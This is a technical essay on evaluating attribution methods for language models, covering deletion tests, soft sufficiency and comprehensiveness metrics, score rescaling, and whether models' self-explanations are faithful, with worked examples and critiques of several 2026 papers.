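Errors in the attribution scores also affect deletion tests. Random errors move unimportant words up the ranking, which tends to lower comprehensiveness and make it vary between runs. In Yang and colleagues' deletion test, KernelSHAP did worse with 200 samples than with 2,000. A poor result may therefore mean only that the researcher used too few samples.

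Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attribution studies includes the baseline, the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance. It also calls for at least one measure of stability alongside a measure of faithfulness. A report of a deletion score also needs to state the replacement function, the number of texts and how the researcher chose the texts.

The score should have a confidence interval, which we can calculate by treating the texts as repeated samples. Suppose a method's comprehensiveness averages 0.38 over 200 texts, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.021, so the interval is 0.34 to 0.42. A second method that averages 0.35 on the same texts would have an overlapping interval. Because some texts are easier for both methods, it is better to compare the methods by subtracting their scores on each text. If these differences average 0.03 with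 a standard deviation of 0.10, their interval is 0.016 to 0.044, and the first method is ahead on this model. The researcher should also repeat the attribution with several random seeds to check that the lead does not depend on one of them.

A claim about an architecture or a training method requires several trained models. Suppose models trained with five different seeds have average scores of 0.38, 0.31, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.39, with a mean of 0.37 and a standard error of 0.019. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 0.32 to 0.42. If each model was tested on 200 texts, treating all 1,000 results as independent would give an interval of about ± 0.02, which is far too narrow.

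## Do these tests work for language models that generate text?

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers, which output only a few probabilities. A language model writing an answer gives every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, a probability of coming next. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A researcher can still mask a word of the prompt and look for a change, but first has to decide which part of this output to use as f(x).

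### Three choices of output

The next token is the closest match to a classifier's output. If a prompt asks for the single word "Positive" or "Negative", the first token usually determines the answer, and f(x) can be that token's logit or its probability. The two can disagree because a token's logit does not reflect how competing tokens score. Suppose "leaves" has a logit of 2, "roots" has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of "leaves" is then 0.73. If adding a word to the prompt raises both logits to 3, that word scores +1 when f(x) is the logit of "leaves", even though it lowers the probability of "leaves" to 0.5. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, chose the logit because the slope of the probability is almost zero when a model is confident. They acknowledge that their method therefore misses effects that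 work by suppressing competing tokens.

For a longer answer, one can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do for an answer r to a prompt p:

log P(r | p) = Σₜ log P(rₜ | p, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The researcher feeds the original answer back to the model with a changed prompt and records each token's probability. Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.36. If masking a prompt word lowers the first to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the product is 0.072 and the answer's log-probability falls by ln 5, or about 1.61. Later tokens often change little in such a test because the earlier part of the answer already makes them predictable. For example, "synthesis" may be likely after "photo" whatever the prompt.

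A third option is to let the model write a new answer and judge whether it means the same as the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the other approach, scoring whole sentences of the prompt instead of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote short biographies from lists of facts, and each attribution method picked the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The model then worked from only the picked facts, and separately from only the remaining facts. The score is how well the picked facts preserve the sentence minus how well the remaining facts do, so higher is better.

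They measured the original sentence's survival in three ways: whether the new text entails it according to a separate model, how similar it is to the closest sentence in the new text, and how probable it still is. These are the results for Llama.

| Facts picked by | Entailment | Similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
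| Rezaee and colleagues' own method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching, which looks for facts that share wording with the sentence, ranks first by a wide margin on log-probability but next to last on entailment. Log-probability favors facts that help the model reproduce the exact words, while entailment allows any wording. A developer who asks why a model made a claim should prefer a measure of meaning, but that measure depends on a second model. Rezaee and colleagues also discard the second model's "neutral" verdict, so when a biography never mentions the fact, its score depends on whether the second model assigns a higher probability to entailment or contradiction.

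### Prompts are long and models remember things

Removing the right facts often made the output only slightly worse. Without the facts that Rezaee and colleagues' method chose, Llama's new biographies still scored 0.512 on entailment, compared with 0.620 when the model had only those facts. They explain that a model can write plausible text from memory. This resembles the "or" model, except that one of the two sources of evidence is in the model's weights, where a deletion test cannot remove it. Low comprehensiveness may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the model did not need the prompt. Running the model with no prompt helps distinguish these cases. The log-probability measure in the table includes this step, since it counts only what the facts add to an empty context.

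Long prompts also contain instructions and formatting. If a test deletes "Answer with one word", the output may change because the task has changed. When a prompt contains a passage or film review, Jantsch and colleagues therefore remove tokens only from that text.

Longer prompts also need more computation. LIME, limited to 1,000 runs per prompt, reaches that limit with ten sentences, because there are 1,024 ways to keep or drop them. On passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, Jantsch and colleagues measured 129 seconds for their method and 5,371 seconds for activation patching, which needs a separate run for each component it tests.

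### Comparing whole distributions

The soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Zhao and Aletras designed for classifiers, need a measure of change that works for a whole vocabulary. Zhao and Shan supplied one in 2024 with the Hellinger distance. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the formula for two next-token distributions P and P′:

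H(P, P′) = √( ½ · Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)² )

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no token has a positive probability in both.

The attribution scores, which must lie between 0 and 1, set the survival probabilities as they do for classifiers. But in Huang and Chan's formula a single random draw either keeps a token's whole embedding or sets it to zero, so each damaged prompt has entire words missing, as in an ordinary deletion test. Only the average over many draws is "soft". If H₀ is the distance between the outputs for the full prompt and for an all-zero prompt, the two metrics are

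soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H(full, kept)) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H(full, removed) / H₀

and higher is better for both.

Suppose only "Positive" and "Negative" are likely to come next, and "Positive" has a probability of 0.9 for the full prompt and 0.5 for the all-zero prompt. H₀ is then 0.325. If the probability of "Positive" is 0.8 with the important words kept, the distance is 0.100 and soft sufficiency is (0.325 − 0.100)/0.325 = 0.69. If it is 0.6 with those words removed, the distance is 0.255 and soft comprehensiveness is 0.255/0.325 = 0.79.

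The distance doesn't show whether a probability rose or fell. A removal that raises the probability of "Positive" from 0.9 to 0.99 counts about as much as one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.73. Soft comprehensiveness can also exceed 1, because a partly damaged prompt may move the output further than an empty one. If the probability of "Positive" fell to 0.2, soft comprehensiveness would be 1.67.

### Giving every method the same number of words

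Huang and Chan used Llama-3.1-8B and long film reviews to measure how much the soft metrics favour methods that score every token highly. The second column is the sum of the scores, which equals the average number of words the sufficiency test keeps. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own attribution method, combines attention with gradients. Value Zeroing blanks out a token's representation inside the model and measures the effect.

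| Method | Words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores rank second on sufficiency, ahead of every established method, and they keep about four times as many words as most of those methods. The evidence is weaker for comprehensiveness, where random scores remove the most words but do no better than the other methods.

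The correction is to rescale each method's scores until their average equals a target share π:

s̃ᵢ = sᵢ^α, with α chosen so that (s̃₁ + … + s̃ₘ) / m = π

Here m is the number of tokens. A power below 1 raises the scores and a power above 1 lowers them, without changing their order. No simple formula gives α, so a program searches for it numerically.

The model f(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄, which takes four words as input, shows the effect. The table lists three methods' scores for the words, from most to least important (the fourth, second, first and third). It also lists the average output when each word is kept with a probability equal to its score.

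| Method | Scores | Average score | Output kept | α for π = 0.6 | Output kept after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81, 0.49, 0.25, 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.85 | 0.60 |

Method C does not distinguish between the words, yet it ranks first before rescaling. After rescaling, C ranks last, and A and B tie because B's scores are the square roots of A's.

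Huang and Chan repeat the test for every π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, average 15 random draws each time, and report the area under the curve. They argue that if a method does well, its scores work as calibrated probabilities of importance. The four-word model gives a reason to doubt this, because at a fixed π the test can favor scores near 0 or 1 over scores proportional to the true contributions. With π = 0.5, the proportional scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 keep an output of 0.60, while scores very close to 1, 1, 0 and 0 keep 0.70.

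The formula also cannot reach every share when some scores are exactly 0, because those scores stay at 0 for every positive α. If a method gives 30% of tokens a score of 0, the share cannot exceed 70%.

### Letting attention move or holding it still

Masking a word in a transformer also changes how much attention the other words receive. If "great" is masked in "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the model may give more attention to "liked" and produce the same output. Huang and Chan therefore run the test in two ways. Dynamic routing recomputes attention for the masked prompt. Fixed routing reuses the attention weights from the original prompt, so a change in the output comes mainly from the missing content.

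Dynamic routing shows how the model would behave with the words missing. Fixed routing comes closer to measuring what the words contributed on the original run, because the model cannot compensate by shifting attention to other words. However, it combines one prompt's attention with another prompt's content, a combination that does not occur in normal use.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

The main comparison covers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both from 2024, on five datasets: two sets of film reviews, yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), questions about stories, and Wikipedia biographies. With dynamic routing, no method dominates on sufficiency. Excluding random scores and ReAGent (a method from Zhao and Shan that replaces prompt words with suggestions from a second model), the averages differ by at most 0.018 on one model and 0.013 on the other. Random scores have clearly lower averages, so the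 metric does detect some differences, but it barely separates the remaining methods.

On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM has the best average on both models. On one, its lead is tiny, 0.520 to DeepLIFT's 0.517, with random scores at 0.499. On the other, it leads 0.919 to 0.887 only because of BoolQ, where the values exceed 1 and even random scores get 1.888. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550 on that model, behind Value Zeroing at 0.568 and attention at 0.567. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset based on its results on these same metrics, while the other methods ran mostly with default settings.

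On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, Grad-ELLM again scores best on comprehensiveness, narrowly ahead of attention (0.420 to 0.416), while attention scores best on sufficiency. The sufficiency results are clearer with fixed routing, where DeepLIFT, input times gradient and the plain gradient are the top three methods on both smaller models.

Most methods beat random scores only when the test keeps or removes more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the model needs a lot of context to do the task or because the methods rank the wrong words highest. The first explanation would fit the earlier evidence that models respond oddly to text with most words missing. Zeroed embeddings are still out-of-distribution inputs for these models, even when the share of words kept is fixed.

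### Do new methods win only their own comparisons?

Two of the papers above also propose attribution methods for generative models, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), proposes a third. Counting the paper on Grad-ELLM, there are four such papers, and none compares its method with any of the other three.

| Method | Models in the comparison | Test | Result for the paper's own method |
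|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B | Soft metrics with a fixed share of words | First on average comprehensiveness, not on sufficiency |
| HETA | Four models, 3 to 70 billion parameters | Soft metrics, and a test with planted evidence | First in every comparison in the main results |
| Layer-wise target propagation | Llama-3.1 8B and five others | Probability of the correct next token | Best total on all three datasets for Llama-3.1 8B |
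| Probabilistic attribution | Six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters | Infidelity and three deletion-type metrics | Best or close to it "in most cases" |

HETA multiplies two factors for each prompt token. The first is how much attention flows from the token to the position of the next token, through all the layers. The second is an equally weighted sum of two measures: the curvature of the output around the token's embedding, and how much the next-token distribution changes when a mask replaces the token. The curvature is meant to catch words that the gradient misses because it is zero. It can do this at a minimum of the function, but not on the flat part of the saturated function from the first section, where the slope and the curvature are both zero. Only the masking measure could help there.

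On a test of long-distance word associations with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scores 10.3 for soft comprehensiveness, and the next best method scores 2.05. But Pramanik and colleagues use the soft metrics as Zhao and Shan adapted them, the version that Huang and Chan found to favour high average scores. Their sufficiency values range from −0.22 to 2.60, while the formula above can only give values from 0 to 1. They must therefore have used a different scale, so the numbers in the two papers are not comparable.

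Their other test resembles the hybrid documents of Poerner and colleagues. It joins a passage from a story to a passage from a science text and asks a question that only the science text answers. The score is the share of the attribution on the science text minus the share on the story. This is a good idea because the right part of the prompt is known in advance. However, the science text always comes second, so a method that favours later words would score well. The reported values are also puzzling, because if the shares add up to 1, as the description states, no score can exceed 1, but HETA gets 4.80 with GPT-J.

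Layer-wise target propagation starts from the vector the model uses to compute the logit of the target token. It passes this vector back through the network, treating each part as linear, and compares the result with each prompt token's embedding. Jantsch and colleagues test the method by setting embeddings to zero and recording the probability of the correct next token. Disruption removes the tokens the method ranks highest, so a lower probability is better. Recovery keeps only those tokens, so a higher probability is better. The table shows the areas under the resulting probability curves for Llama-3.1-8B. Known 1000 consists of short factual statements to complete.

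| Method | Known 1000, disruption | Known 1000, recovery | SQuAD, disruption | SQuAD, recovery | Film reviews, disruption | Film reviews, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 5.79 | 33.88 | 17.73 | 92.51 | 69.34 | 99.51 |
| Attention, last layer | 5.26 | 24.83 | 21.96 | 82.04 | 79.68 | 91.57 |
| Attention, mean | 6.57 | 25.78 | 17.06 | 89.46 | 79.89 | 91.42 |
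| Integrated gradients | 9.92 | 24.49 | 17.92 | 79.53 | 81.29 | 92.41 |
| Random | 14.22 | 22.78 | 50.64 | 52.39 | 84.44 | 85.93 |

The new method has the best recovery on all three datasets, and its lead is large on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On the other two datasets, one of the attention methods has better disruption. These mixed results are more believable than a win on every measure would be. The test uses only the order of the tokens, so a method gains no advantage from giving them high scores on average.

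The two random results in the table should be equal, because removing random tokens and keeping random tokens produce the same kinds of text, but on Known 1000 they differ by 8.56. Probably one average includes the full prompt and the other includes the empty one. For a ten-token prompt with a starting probability of 0.8, that alone would make a difference of 8 points. The difference affects all methods equally, but it makes the totals on short prompts look better than they are.

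Probabilistic attribution takes the most care over what replaces a missing word. The score of the prompt token at position i is

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / Σᵥ w(v) · P(r | p with v at position i) ]

where v runs over the whole vocabulary and w(v) is the probability, according to the model itself, that v would stand at that position given the rest of the prompt. In "The capital of France is", suppose the only plausible words for the fourth position are "France" with a weight of 0.5 and two other countries with 0.25 each. If the answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 with "France" and 0 with the others, the average is 0.45, and "France" scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the rest of the prompt made "capital" 99% certain, "capital" would score about 0.01 at most, even if deleting it would ruin the answer. The method measures what a word adds to the words around it, which is not quite what a deletion test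 measures.

The score is negative if a different word in the prompt would have made the model's answer more likely. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled reply to a prompt that labelled its text "Passage", and part of that label had a negative score. Shilpika and colleagues used the score to choose "Sentence" as a replacement, and the model then gave a coherent answer. This example is more convincing than their metrics, which cover only seven prompts. The method also requires about five million model runs for a 50-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though restricting the sum to the most likely words would reduce this.

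Results for older methods also conflict between papers. In the HETA paper's tests of Llama-3.1-70B on questions about stories, ReAGent scores 1.28 for soft comprehensiveness and integrated gradients score 0.13. Huang and Chan find integrated gradients ahead of ReAGent on one of their smaller models and slightly behind on the other. The conflict could have several causes, since the models differ and Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings to save time. It is still a reason not to choose a method based on one paper's results.

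### Can a model name its own reasons?

Anyone can ask a language model which parts of the prompt mattered, without access to its weights. Researchers can test the reply as they test computed scores, by removing or keeping the parts the model named. Rezaee and colleagues did this with the facts in their biography prompts. The table compares entailment results for facts picked by the models that wrote the biographies, by other models, and by computed methods.

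| Facts picked by | Llama's biographies | Gemma's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.050 | 0.168 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' own method | 0.108 | 0.228 |

Rezaee and colleagues report that their method does better than the models' own picks, which is true for Llama but not for Gemma, whose own picks are the best in its column. Gemma also explained Llama's biographies better than Llama did, so its success may be due more to general skill at the task than to special knowledge of itself. The result also depends on the choice of output. When the researchers measured similarity instead of entailment, the score for Gemma's picks on its own biographies fell to −0.065, well below LIME's 0.298.

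The comparison has the same weakness that Huang and Chan found in the soft metrics, because the methods pick different numbers of facts. Picking more facts improves both halves of the result, since the model has more information in the first case and less in the second. A method that picked every fact would do extremely well. The negative results for random choice are probably due as much to how few facts it picked as to their irrelevance.

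Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models know something about themselves that others do not, using explanations in prose. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a similar question in which one or two details differ. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

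normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, it removes a third of the errors, and the gain is 0.33.

The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop is evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of the gain came from explanations that any capable model could have written. Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors.

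### Stated confidence and explanations of doubt

In initial experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that the gain from an explanation was larger when the model stated higher confidence. Users may see this stated confidence alongside the explanation, so a low value could warn them that the explanation is poor. But the link may have another cause. A model that is unsure may answer the same question differently on different runs, and then no explanation can make it fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimate that this randomness alone limits the gain to 77.8%. Brom and Weigang reported only a weak relationship between confidence and faithfulness, but they used computed probabilities and a different measure of faithfulness, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

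The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on CLUE, a method for explaining the sources of a model's uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Entropy is a natural basis for testing such explanations because it measures how evenly the model divides its probability between the possible verdicts. One can change each word in the evidence in turn, measure how much the entropy changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the words that affected it most.

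A test based on entropy gives different results from one based on the verdict. If changing a word lowers the probability of "true" from 0.7 to 0.3, the verdict flips but the entropy stays at 0.88 bits, so an explanation of the model's uncertainty need not mention that word. If the change lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the verdict stays the same but the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so a faithful explanation of the uncertainty should mention the word.
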